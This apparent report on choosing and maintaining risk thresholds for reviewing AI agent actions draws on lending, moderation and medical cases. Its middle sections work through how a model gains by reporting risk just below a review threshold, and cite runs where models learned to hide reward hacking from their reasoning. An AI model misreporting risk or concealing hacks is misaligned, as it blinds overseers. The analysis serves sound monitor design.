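| Each day | Fewest reviews (B) | Middle | Fewest misses (A) |
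|---|---|---|---|
| Actions flagged | 110 | 300 | 585 |
| Harmful actions caught | 60 | 81 | 90 |
| Harmful actions missed | 40 | 19 | 10 |
| False alarms | 50 | 219 | 495 |
| Reviewers' time, at 2 minutes each | under 4 hours | 10 hours | over 19 hours |
| Extra reviews for each extra catch | 2 | 9 | 32 |

The last row compares each preset with the one to its left, and the first preset with flagging nothing. It is meant to counter sluggish beta, because the overseer can compare it directly with their own answer about how many reviews they would do to prevent a miss. Someone who would do 20 should choose the middle preset, since 9 is below 20 and 32 is above it. Someone who would do 50 should choose A. Neither has to judge whether a predictive value of 15% is good enough.

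The display should also state the share of flags that are correct and give the reason in the same sentence, such as "15 of every 100 flags are correct, because only 1 action in 100 is harmful". This helps reviewers too. In the second factory experiment, where following the signal was always the right choice, students who saw predictive values followed it 97% of the time, compared with 92% for students who didn't see them.

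Each number needs a range, which will be much wider for misses than for flags. After 20 days, the random audit described earlier would give a range of about 3 to 25 misses a day at threshold A. An overseer who sees only "10" can't tell that this is the least certain number in the column. The display should include a note if the audit is too small to distinguish the number of misses at two presets.

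#### Sample cases

Below the table, the display can show about ten actions that score just above each threshold and ten that score just below it, so that the overseer can see what kind of work the system will interrupt, which isn't clear from counts alone. The system should pick these actions at random from recent logs, because a designer who picks them by hand can make any threshold look sensible.

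These examples can't show how common harm is. If actions near the threshold have a 2% risk, all ten examples will be harmless about four times in five, and the overseer may conclude that the threshold is too low. The display should therefore give the number of harmful actions expected among 100 such cases. It should also include a few examples that never change, so that the overseer doesn't judge each month's borderline cases only against each other.

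#### How much evidence each part has

| Part of the display | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Share of flags that are correct | Two experiments in which it improved scores compared with no display, though settings were worse when costs mattered most |
| Hit and false-alarm rates | Better scores than with no display in one of the same two experiments |
| Counts instead of percentages | Experiments on interpreting test results, but not on setting thresholds |
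| Three presets | A questionnaire in which six of eight specialists opposed a slider, and the arithmetic above |
| Extra reviews for each extra catch | An argument from people's weak response to costs |
| Sample cases near the threshold | An argument from how people judge cases by comparison |

The experiments that Botzer and colleagues cite found that people work out predictive values more accurately from counts, such as "9 of 10 harmful cases", than from percentages. It is reasonable to expect the same benefit here, but there is little evidence for the display as a whole, so the designer should compare it with a plain slider before relying on it. Half the overseers could use each version on the same logged cases, and the designer could then compare the total cost of the two groups' choices, using the cost ratios the overseers were given.

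### Testing the overseer

Before an overseer takes responsibility for a live threshold, the organisation can check whether the overseer understands what the threshold does. Three short tasks cover the mistakes people made in the experiments. All three can use logged cases, so nobody has to change the live system.

The overseer first predicts the effect of a change that the display doesn't show. For example, the overseer might estimate how many actions the system will flag at threshold A if only 10 of the agent's daily actions are harmful. The answer is about 510. An overseer who expects flags to fall by nine tenths, as the number of harmful actions does, has forgotten the false alarms. The overseer should also predict the result of moving between two settings and compare the prediction with a replay of last month's log.

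For the second task, the overseer chooses a preset when a miss is as bad as 5 reviews, then 20, then 50. The right answers are B, the middle preset and A. Someone who picks the middle one each time isn't responding to costs at all. A slider gives a finer measure:

response = ln(change in the cost ratio implied by the threshold) / ln(change in the stated cost ratio)

Each change is the new ratio divided by the old one. Suppose a miss was as bad as 50 reviews and is now only as bad as 20. With a calibrated score, the threshold should rise from 2% to 5%. If the overseer raises it only to 2.5%, the implied ratio falls from 50 to 40, and the response is ln 0.8 / ln 0.4, or 24%, where 100% is a perfect response. The students in the first factory experiment averaged about 26%, so an organisation should expect many sensible people to do badly on this task at first.

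The third task checks whether the overseer makes the same choice twice. They choose a preset for six situations with different costs and base rates, then choose again at least a week later, with the situations reordered and new sample cases. Someone who guesses will match about two of their six earlier choices, and has less than a 2% chance of matching five or more. The organisation can show the overseer a long run of harmless actions before some of the repeated choices. If they then pick a different preset than before, their standard may be shifting with the mix of cases. Consistency means little without the second task, because a person who always picks the middle preset will match every time.

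Each kind of failure has a different remedy. An overseer who predicts wrongly needs a clearer display or practice with replayed logs. If the overseer's choices vary from week to week, the organisation can average several answers or have a small group decide. An overseer who predicts well and chooses consistently, but barely adjusts the threshold when the consequences of errors change, can still do the most important part of the job, which is to say how many extra reviews are worth doing to avoid one miss. The system can then calculate the threshold from this, and the overseer can check the expected flags and misses before approving it.

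## Preventing scores from being gamed around the threshold

A system forecasts how many cases a threshold will flag and miss using scores from before anyone had a reason to change them. Once the threshold is in force, people and models that benefit from a score on one side of it may alter the score or its inputs. Lenders have good records of this because they use fixed cut-offs and later learn which borrowers defaulted.

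### Loan officers who tried again

In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied a large European bank that had taken lending decisions away from its loan officers. An officer typed in an applicant's details, and a statistical model returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24. The system rejected anyone whose rating was worse than the cut-off. Officers couldn't overrule it, but they could change the details and ask for a new rating. They earned a bonus of up to 25% of their salary for the loans they made, whether or not borrowers repaid them.

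The data cover 242,011 applications that 5,634 officers handled between May 2008 and June 2010. Officers asked for more ratings when the first one fell on the wrong side of the cut-off. Until the end of 2008 the cut-off was 14, and officers requested an average of 2.09 ratings for applications first rated 14 and 3.23 for those first rated 15. After the bank tightened the cut-off to 11 in January 2009 because of the financial crisis, the jump in requests moved too, with an average of 1.93 ratings for applications first rated 11 and 2.76 for those first rated 12.

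Some officers were surely correcting typing errors. But if that were the whole explanation, loans with many attempts should default no more often than other loans with the same final rating. At the cut-off, they defaulted much more often within 12 months:

| Final rating | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (the cut-off until December 2008) | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| 11 (the cut-off from January 2009) | 7.83% | 10.11% |

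Away from the cut-off, the difference was not significant. Defaults were also higher when the attempts followed each other quickly. An applicant's first rating predicted default, but the later improvement did not. In one case, an officer cut a customer's recorded debts from €23,000 to €10,000, which got the loan past the cut-off. The officer then tried €19,000, which failed again, so the officer went back to €10,000 and made the loan.

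A bank that chose a cut-off of 14 because borrowers with that score default about 7% of the time was therefore also accepting a group that defaulted 12% of the time. The bank already checked the paperwork for a random sample of loans, but this evidently didn't stop the practice. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), the later version of the study, estimates that the officers' incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

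### A cut-off that changed how carefully lenders looked

A threshold can also make a score less reliable even when nobody has altered the score. In the 2000s, American lenders sold most of their riskier mortgages to investors in bundles, a practice called securitisation. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) examined more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Many investors followed a rule of thumb that borrowers should have a FICO credit score of at least 620. Among loans with little paperwork, lenders sold more than twice as many just above 620 as just below it.

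The loans just above 620 defaulted more often within two years than those just below, even though a borrower with 621 points should be a very slightly better risk than one with 619. The difference was about half to one percentage point, on an average default rate of 5%. Keys and colleagues think lenders knew the loans above 620 would be easy to sell, and so took less care over things the score leaves out, such as whether a borrower's income was stable. The number of loans with full paperwork jumped similarly at a score of 600, but there was no significant difference in defaults. This fits their explanation, because full paperwork left lenders less to find out for themselves.

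*Securitization and Moral Hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2011) gives a different explanation. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, told lenders to look harder at applicants below certain scores, and software spread the rule through the industry. If this explanation is right, lenders would have been less careful above 620 even with loans they meant to keep.

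The two explanations differ over whether the share of loans that lenders sell jumps at 620. Keys and colleagues couldn't test this with their main data, which contain only sold loans. Bubb and Kaufman used data that include loans the lenders kept, and found that the number of loans and the default rate both jump at 620 but the share sold does not. Keys and colleagues replied that this result came from mixing two separate markets. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets were hardly separate, since 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to buyers from both markets at different times. Bubb and Kaufman have the better case about 620, because they observe the share sold. Selling loans may still have weakened lenders' checks in other ways. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) reports evidence that it did for risky loans with little paperwork.

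Both sides accept that lenders checked loans just above the cut-off less carefully and that more of those loans defaulted. The same could happen with an AI agent if its users stop reading any action that scores below the threshold. A harm rate measured while users still read every action would then be too low, and the designer would have to measure it again with the threshold in force.

### Strategic classification

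Economists and computer scientists call the study of such gaming strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. In the basic theory, a designer publishes a rule for accepting people, and each person can then spend money or effort to change the features that the rule uses. People do this only if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort, and they change no more than they have to.

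Suppose acceptance is worth $200 to every applicant and each extra point on a credit score costs $10. If the threshold is 620, everyone with a true score between 600 and 620 will buy enough points to score exactly 620, and nobody else will change their score. A designer who expects this can raise the threshold to 640, so that only people with true scores of at least 620 pass. But an honest applicant with a true score of 625 then has to spend $150 to pass, even though they already met the standard of 620.

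Raising the threshold also works only if everyone pays the same price per point. Suppose some applicants can buy points for $5 each and so can add 40. One of them with a true score of 600 reaches 640 and passes, while someone with a true score of 615 who pays the full price fails.

The European bank's officers behaved much as the theory predicts. After the bank tightened its cut-off, they made more attempts for applications that started at 12, 13 or 14, which now needed a small change in score to pass. They made fewer for most of those that started at 15 or worse, which had become too hard to get through. The bank had tightened its cut-off to reduce risk in a recession, but one effect was to shift the manipulation to a different group of borrowers.

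Some changes made to meet a threshold also reduce the actual risk, so they aren't gaming. A borrower who pays off a debt to reach a credit score of 620 has become less risky to lend to. Likewise, an agent that makes a backup before deleting a table lowers both its risk score and the harm it could do. Describing the same deletion in milder terms is gaming, because it lowers only the score. Designers should therefore prefer inputs that are hard to change without changing the risk itself.

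### A model that reports its own risk

The problem is sharper when the score is simply a model's own statement of how risky its action is. The squared-error penalty that Damani and colleagues used for stated confidence is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest report gets the best average result. If the true probability of harm is p and the model reports q, its average penalty is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

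The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only if the report is honest.

Now suppose the overseer sends every action with a reported risk of 0.05 or more to a reviewer, and that a review costs the model 0.01 on the same scale, perhaps because delayed tasks earn less reward in training. For an action with a true risk above 0.05, an honest report adds 0.01 to the penalty. A report just under 0.05 avoids the review and adds (p − 0.05)² instead. The false report is cheaper whenever:

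(p − 0.05)² < 0.01, which means p < 0.15

| True risk | Added penalty for reporting just under 5% | Cost of the avoided review | Net gain from the false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0100 |
| 8% | 0.0009 | 0.01 | 0.0091 |
| 10% | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0075 |
| 15% | 0.0100 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.0225 | 0.01 | −0.0125 |

So the model gains by reporting just under 5% for any true risk between 5% and 15%. The model need not intend to deceive, because reinforcement learning strengthens whichever reports have earned more reward. If 200 of the agent's daily actions have true risks in that range, averaging 10%, the overseer will see 200 reports of just under 5% and expect about 10 harmful actions. About 20 will be harmful, and nobody will review any of the 200.

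The model gains by under-reporting over a range of true risks √(c/w) wide, where c is the cost of a review and w is the weight on the squared error. The square root makes this incentive hard to remove. Cutting the cost of a review to a quarter only halves the range, and cutting it to a hundredth only narrows the range from ten percentage points to one.

The damage is limited as long as the stakes are small. If the break-even probability is 5%, a miss is as bad as 20 reviews. Failing to review an action with a 10% risk then loses the overseer one review's worth on average (20 × 0.10 − 1), and at 15% the loss is two. If a flag instead means that the system blocks the action and the model fails its task, a loss of 0.25 for the model, the range runs from 5% to 55%. Failing to review an action at the top of that range loses the overseer ten reviews' worth on average.

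#### Paying back the cost of a review

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) analyses the same problem with a human forecaster. A mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless the chance of rain is above some threshold, in which case she will hire a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor hires it. Under an ordinary scoring rule, the forecaster still has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain when the true chance is just below the threshold.

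Boutilier proposes subtracting from the forecaster's payment whatever they gain from the mayor's decision. He proves that every payment scheme that keeps such a forecaster honest must be a proper score minus that gain. Similarly, the designer would give the agent back 0.01 whenever a review takes place.

The designer has to know the stake quite precisely. If the model's true loss from a review is 0.0125 and the designer gives back 0.01, the remaining 0.0025 still makes false reports worthwhile for true risks between 5% and 10%. If the true loss is only 0.0075, the model gains from being reviewed, so it benefits from reporting every action with a risk above zero at 5%, which would overwhelm the reviewers. Boutilier proves a general limit for scoring rules of this kind, in which the largest worthwhile misreport also grows with the square root of the uncertainty about the expert's stake.

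He also notes that no compensation is necessary if the expert and the decision-maker want the same decisions. A designer can bring this about by penalizing the model for missed harm at the same ratio the overseer uses to weigh misses against reviews. If a miss is as bad as 20 reviews and the model gains 0.01 by avoiding a review, the penalty is 0.20 for each harmful action that ran without one. For an action with a 10% risk, avoiding review then gains the model 0.01 but adds an average penalty of 0.02, even before counting the squared error. The gain and the average penalty are equal at the overseer's threshold of 5%, so honest reports are best for the model on both sides of it. This is probably the better of the two schemes, because the overseer has to estimate the ratio anyway to set the threshold. However, it requires somebody to notice the harm.

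### When the report decides which outcomes anyone sees

If a reviewer stops an action, nobody sees what it would have done, so the risk report can't be checked against the outcome. A rain forecast doesn't have this problem, because the weather doesn't depend on what anyone decides. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that when the decision determines which outcomes are seen, ordinary scoring rules can reward dishonest reports, even from an expert with no stake in the decision.

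*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which an expert earns more by lying. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are a 2/3 chance for solar and 2/5 for wind. The expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays the expert for improving the forecast for whichever investment it makes. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind and pays nothing, because the expert hasn't improved the wind forecast. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns 2/9 on average for the correction.

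Chen and colleagues prove that the decision-maker must take every action with some probability, however small, to make honesty strictly best in such a market. With a single expert, this holds for almost all reports. The decision-maker must then divide the payment for each outcome by the probability of the action that led to it. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant might pick any question, and gives more weight to questions they are less likely to pick, students have no reason to neglect any.

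Without the weights, an agent can lower its average penalty by under-reporting the risk of a dangerous action. Suppose reviewers judge every flagged action, but people learn the outcome of only a random 10% of the rest. If an action is 90% likely to be harmful, an honest report has an average penalty of 0.09, plus 0.01 for the review, or 0.10 in total. A report just under the 5% threshold would have an average penalty of 0.81 if somebody always checked the outcome, but with a 10% chance of a check the average is only 0.08. If the designer multiplies the penalty by ten for the unflagged actions that are checked, the average returns to 0.81 and the honest report has the lower penalty.

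Randomising requires the decision-maker to sometimes take an action that the report advises against, and occasionally the worst one available. The probability of this can be tiny, but if the system lets one in 1,000 blocked actions run, the designer has to multiply the penalty by 1,000, which makes training very noisy. For actions too dangerous to run at all, the designer again has to use a reviewer's opinion in place of the outcome. Randomising also doesn't address the burden of a review, since Chen and colleagues assume an expert who doesn't mind which action the decision-maker takes.

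#### Asking for a recommendation instead

A decision-maker can avoid randomising by asking an expert for a recommendation and always following it. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that the expert can then be given a strict incentive to reveal the best action and its expected value to the decision-maker, but no other information about what the action might lead to. Paying for any other kind of accuracy would encourage the expert to recommend actions with predictable results.

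Under squared error, an honest report of a 10% risk of harm has an average penalty of 0.09, while an honest report of certain harm has a penalty of zero. A model that chooses its own actions and earns reward only for accurate risk reports therefore does better by choosing the certain harm than the 10% risk.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every scheme that works amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's project. For the agent, this would mean a reward proportional to everything the overseer cares about, including finished tasks, misses and reviewers' time. The overseer could then trust the agent's recommendation to review an action, to the extent that the reward measured those things correctly. But the agent would have no incentive to state the probability of harm separately, so the overseer would have no score on which to move a threshold. The overseer's cost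 ratio would be built into the reward, and changing it would mean retraining the model. An overseer who wants an adjustable threshold needs a different source for the probability.

### What happens when developers train against a grader

These results describe a reporter that always finds the report that benefits it most. Trained models are less thorough, but in experiments so far, when developers optimise against a grader, the grade still tends to improve more than the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

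Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of optimising against an imperfect score in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then optimised a language model's answers against the imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. Random errors alone would produce some gap, because the highest scores in any selection tend to be overestimates, but here further optimisation also made the answers worse by the large model's standard.

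Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. People or other models can check this text for signs of misbehaviour, although it is not a grade. One such sign is talk of reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that a penalty for such shortcuts had been applied by accident to a model's written reasoning.

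Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

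A threshold on such a signal could mislead an overseer. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned 89 of the 100 in its reasoning, but only 80 of the 126. An overseer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a 10% fall, while the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. This is one small run, and solution features are an imperfect measure of hacking. But Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found the same pattern in 2025, when they penalised a model for stating plans to cheat on programming tasks and it learned to cheat without stating them.

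Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The drawback of this rule is that developers must leave an obvious warning sign alone during training and correct the behaviour in other ways. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was very good at controlling what its reasoning shows, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test for it didn't exist yet.

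### Defences and their costs

#### A separate scorer

The most direct defence is to have a different model score each action, so that whether the action gets reviewed doesn't depend on the acting model's own report. This requires at least one extra model call per action. The separate scorer may also have less information, for example about what the agent has already tried or why it chose a command.

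Separating the scorer from the party taking the action doesn't prevent gaming if that party still supplies the inputs. The European bank's rating model was separate from its loan officers, but they changed the ratings by changing the figures they entered. An agent's scorer should therefore read the command and the state of the system directly, and treat the agent's explanation as a claim to be checked. The developer should also keep the scorer's output out of the agent's reward, because otherwise the agent can learn to exploit the scorer during training, as it can with other graders.

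A variant that takes fewer resources is to let the acting party report but have someone else take over later. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studies a bank that regularly moved its loan officers to new borrowers. Officers who expected a successor reported more accurately and included more bad news, because bad news that a successor uncovers harms an officer's career more than bad news the officer reports. For an agent, a second model that re-scores finished sessions could serve as the successor, provided that the differences it finds have consequences. However, the bank loses some of what an officer has learned about a borrower each time it moves the officer.

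#### Random review regardless of score

Random review is already useful for calibration, but it removes little of the incentive to under-report. If reviewers check 10% of the actions below the threshold, an action with a falsely low risk score still has a 90% chance of avoiding review. In the worked example, the range of true risks worth under-reporting shrinks from 5–15% to 5–14.5%. Reviewers would have to check 75% of the actions below the threshold to halve that range. In the running example, checking even 10% would add about 940 reviews a day, more than all the flags at threshold A.

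Random review can deter false reports if reviewers can prove that a particular report was false and the penalty is larger than the gain from a false report divided by the chance of a check. With a gain of 0.01 and checks on 2% of actions, the penalty has to exceed 0.5. But it is hard to prove that a report was false. One harmful action with a reported risk of 4.9% doesn't show that the report was dishonest, because about one in twenty such actions would be harmful even if every report were honest. Berg and colleagues similarly say the officers' changes were often so subtle that the bank could hardly have verified them.

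#### Outcome checks

Dishonest reports do show up when many are checked together. If 200 actions with reported risks just under 5% include 20 harmful ones instead of the expected 10, the excess is very unlikely to be chance. The designer can then recalibrate that part of the scale or lower the threshold. Such checks would also have exposed the loan officers, since the bank had the default rates and one of its systems had stored every attempt. But its risk managers rarely looked at that system, and the official records kept only the last attempt.

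The main drawbacks are delay and the work of labelling, which increases as the harm gets rarer. The bank had to wait a year to see defaults, and officers kept making loans in the meantime. Linking rewards to outcomes makes the checks more effective but can also penalise the reporter for bad luck. A loan officer whose bonus depended on defaults would lose money in a recession, and might then turn down good borrowers.

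#### Watching for bunching

Gaming often leaves too many cases just on the favourable side of the threshold and too few on the other. A standard test for this, published by the economist Justin McCrary in 2008, fits a smooth curve to the histogram of scores on each side of the threshold and checks whether the two curves meet. In the worked example, we might expect about 80 actions a day between 4% and 5%, based on the neighbouring scores. The 200 under-reported actions would raise that to 280, and there would be almost none between 5% and 15%.

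The test needs no labels and works within days, but it can raise false alarms and miss dishonest reports. Language models cluster on round numbers anyway, so a heap at 5% or 95% may have nothing to do with the threshold. The number of American mortgages jumped at a credit score of 620 because of lenders' decisions about whom to lend to, not because of altered scores. A better test is to move the threshold for a random part of the traffic and see whether the heap moves too, as the loan officers' extra attempts did in 2009. This means handling some cases at a threshold the overseer thinks slightly wrong. If a developer starts to penalise bunching in training, the heap may also disappear while the reports stay dishonest.

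Another suggestion is to keep the threshold secret. Boutilier concludes that this reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it, because an expert can still guess roughly where the threshold lies. A model that goes through thousands of reports and reviews in training also has evidence of where it lies. Secrecy also makes it harder for an overseer to explain decisions to the people they affect.

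#### Graded responses

In all the examples so far, a tiny change in the score at the threshold brings a large change in treatment. Under the bank's fees, for example, an officer earned about 20 times as much from getting a loan approved as from improving an approved applicant's rating by one step. Between the first attempt and the last, ratings improved by 0.608 of a step for applications that had started on the wrong side of the cut-off, and by only 0.023 of a step for the others.

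A designer can make the chance of review rise gradually with the reported risk instead of jumping at a threshold. Suppose the chance of review is twice the reported risk, so that a report of 5% is reviewed 10% of the time and a report of 50% is always reviewed. If the model is scored by squared error, with a penalty of 0.01 for being reviewed, its best-scoring report is one percentage point below the true risk over most of the range. This is much less harmful than reports bunching just under a 5% threshold, because the reports keep their order and the designer can add the missing point back. Once a model reports both a true 6% and a true 14% as just under 5%, nobody can tell them apart.

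With this slope, however, reviewers miss some actions that the overseer considers worth reviewing. An action with a 10% risk has an 18% chance of review, and one with a 20% risk has a 38% chance. The step would have caught every action above 15%, even with dishonest reports. A steeper slope catches more of these actions but distorts the reports proportionally more. If the slope were five times as steep, reports would fall five points below the true risk, and every risk under 5% would be reported as zero. The designer can instead guarantee review for the highest scores and use a gentle slope below them. This leaves a smaller step, at a point where fewer actions lie.

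## Keeping a threshold valid when the model or the cases change

A threshold can stop working even if nobody tries to game it. A developer may replace the scorer with a version that gives the same cases different scores, or the cases themselves may change. Either way, an unchanged threshold no longer has the effect the overseer chose it for.

### Perspective API

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw says in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will close after 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service and finds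 that its score never had a settled meaning.

Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. But its instructions to the people who labelled the training data let them call a comment toxic if it met either condition. A rude joke that kept everyone talking could therefore count as toxic in training but not under the published definition. Researchers also used Jigsaw's toxicity score to measure other things, such as hate speech and political incivility. On tweets from the US Congress, no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33 against human labels of incivility.

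Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic. Even if 80% of the texts that scored 0.8 in that set were toxic, correcting for the base rate lowers the figure to about 17% on a forum where one comment in twenty is toxic. Users nevertheless chose thresholds study by study, often without reporting them. *RealToxicityPrompts*, a widely used set of 100,000 sentences, uses a threshold of 0.5, while other studies used 0.7. According to the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, its comment software had a default threshold of "0.8 or 80%" and showed moderators a "Toxic Probability Score", a label that suggested the number was a probability. The same threshold also worked very differently across languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

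#### What retraining did to the thresholds

Jigsaw retrained the model without offering fixed versions, and said it couldn't notify users of every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023 and comparing the results with the published scores, which dated from before September 2020. They report that the number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell by 49%, although the counts in their table, 21,744 and 11,676, give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

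The prompts are the first parts of longer sentences. The dataset's creators had picked about 25,000 whole sentences from each quarter of the scale, so the new scores also show how the effect depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Sentences at or above it, old scores | With the 2023 scores | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 75,000 | 50,743 | −32% |
| 0.5 | about 50,000 | 24,947 | −50% |
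| 0.75 | about 25,000 | 5,228 | −79% |

These figures probably overstate the change in an ordinary stream of comments because the creators chose the sentences by their old scores. The old version had probably overrated many sentences in the top quarter, so any different version would score them lower on average.

HELM, a public benchmark of language models, used Perspective to score the toxicity of each model's answers when it added the model, and never rescored them. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the answers, about six months after HELM's release, 13 of the 37 models got different results. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its share of toxic answers fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

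Retraining Perspective was reasonable, because people invent new slurs and coded phrases, and a frozen scorer would miss more of them every year. But users needed notice of each change and a period in which they could run both versions. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which helps researchers, but a platform that wants to carry its own threshold over to a replacement has to score a sample of its own comments with both tools before Perspective closes at the end of the year.

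### OpenAI's moderation scores

Some of those platforms will presumably move to OpenAI's free moderation service. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) said that the new model's scores better represented the probability of a policy violation and would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". OpenAI's current guide warns that thresholds may need resetting after an upgrade. Both statements can be true, because scores can be more consistent than before and still move enough to change what a threshold blocks.

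The guide's sample code requests a model called "omni-moderation-latest", and Hartmann and colleagues object that the model behind this name can change. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a dated version, which is safer to request because a later upgrade should not silently replace it. The evaluations in that document date from the model's release in September 2024 and don't cover newer datasets. Even with a fixed version, a threshold can still become invalid if what people post changes.

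### Lower heart-risk estimates and the old cut-offs

American doctors decide whether to offer cholesterol-lowering statins partly based on a patient's estimated risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Under the 2018 guideline, they calculated this risk with the pooled cohort equations and recommended a statin at 7.5% or above. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced replacement equations called PREVENT. According to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026*, PREVENT ranks people about as well as the old equations, but its estimates for the same person tend to be 40% to 50% lower.

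Diao, Shi and colleagues, in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, estimated what would happen if doctors switched to PREVENT and kept the old cut-offs. The number of adults taking or advised to take statins would fall by 14.3 million, and the number for blood-pressure drugs by 2.62 million. Over ten years, this could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*, a study of primary care patients at Vanderbilt, shows the effect on new prescriptions. Eligibility fell by 78% among patients not yet on statins.

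Whether this would be a mistake depends on why the cut-off was 7.5%. If the benefits of a statin outweigh its harms only at a true risk of 7.5%, doctors who relied on inflated estimates had been treating too many people, and the fall would be a correction. If the guideline's authors were content with the group of people the old rule selected, the cut-off should come down with the estimates. When the Heart Association introduced PREVENT, it said doctors could use it within the existing guidelines. The newer guidelines lowered the cut-offs instead:

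| Decision | Old equations | PREVENT |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs for mildly raised blood pressure (2025) | 10% | 7.5% |
| Statin recommended (2026) | 7.5% | 5% |
| Statin reasonable after discussion (2026) | 5% | 3% |

The blood-pressure guideline also changed the event being predicted. Its 7.5% threshold refers to the risk of all cardiovascular disease, including heart failure, while the old 10% threshold covered only heart attacks, strokes and related deaths. *Shifting Thresholds* (Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of adults eligible for treatment rose only from 36.4% to 36.6%. The share can stay stable while the people who qualify change, though few people were affected here. About 523,000 became eligible, 88% of them women, and about 101,000 lost eligibility, 87% of them men.

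The statin guideline had a much larger effect. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of its changes. Switching equations at the old cut-off removed 10.4 million people from the stronger recommendation, and lowering the cut-off to 5% restored 7.4 million, for a net loss of 3 million. The share of Black adults taking or advised to take statins fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for all adults. For the weaker recommendation, the number of people rose by 20.8 million. Most of that increase came from a new rule under which a statin is reasonable for people aged 30 to 59 whose thirty-year risk is at least 10%.

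Other estimates of the increase differ because they cover different groups. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) puts it at nearly 25 million, and also identifies the thirty-year rule as the main cause. Someone who knew only that the ten-year cut-off had moved from 5% to 3% to match the new equations would have expected almost no change. A designer who changes the scorer, the threshold and the rules together should therefore estimate the effect of each change separately, as Diao and colleagues did.

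#### Equal numbers or equal risk

The guideline gives two reasons for its 3% cut-off. The new cut-off selects about as many people as the old 5% cut-off did, and in trials the benefits of statins exceeded the harms for people with a ten-year risk of 3% or more.

For the old cut-off of 7.5%, the two approaches give similar new cut-offs. HCPLive (2025) reports an analysis in which a PREVENT cut-off of 4% came closest to selecting the same number of people as the old one. Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, cite findings that the old equations overestimated risk by 40% to 80%. An old estimate of 7.5% would then correspond to a true risk of 4.2% to 5.4%, which includes the guideline's 5%.

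PREVENT's lower estimates may be too low for deciding who should start a statin. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* compared both sets of equations with patients' outcomes. Among people who weren't taking statins, PREVENT underestimated the risk and the old equations came closer. A doctor deciding whether to start a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one. If many people in the recent data were already taking statins, the drugs would have prevented some events and so lowered the estimates.

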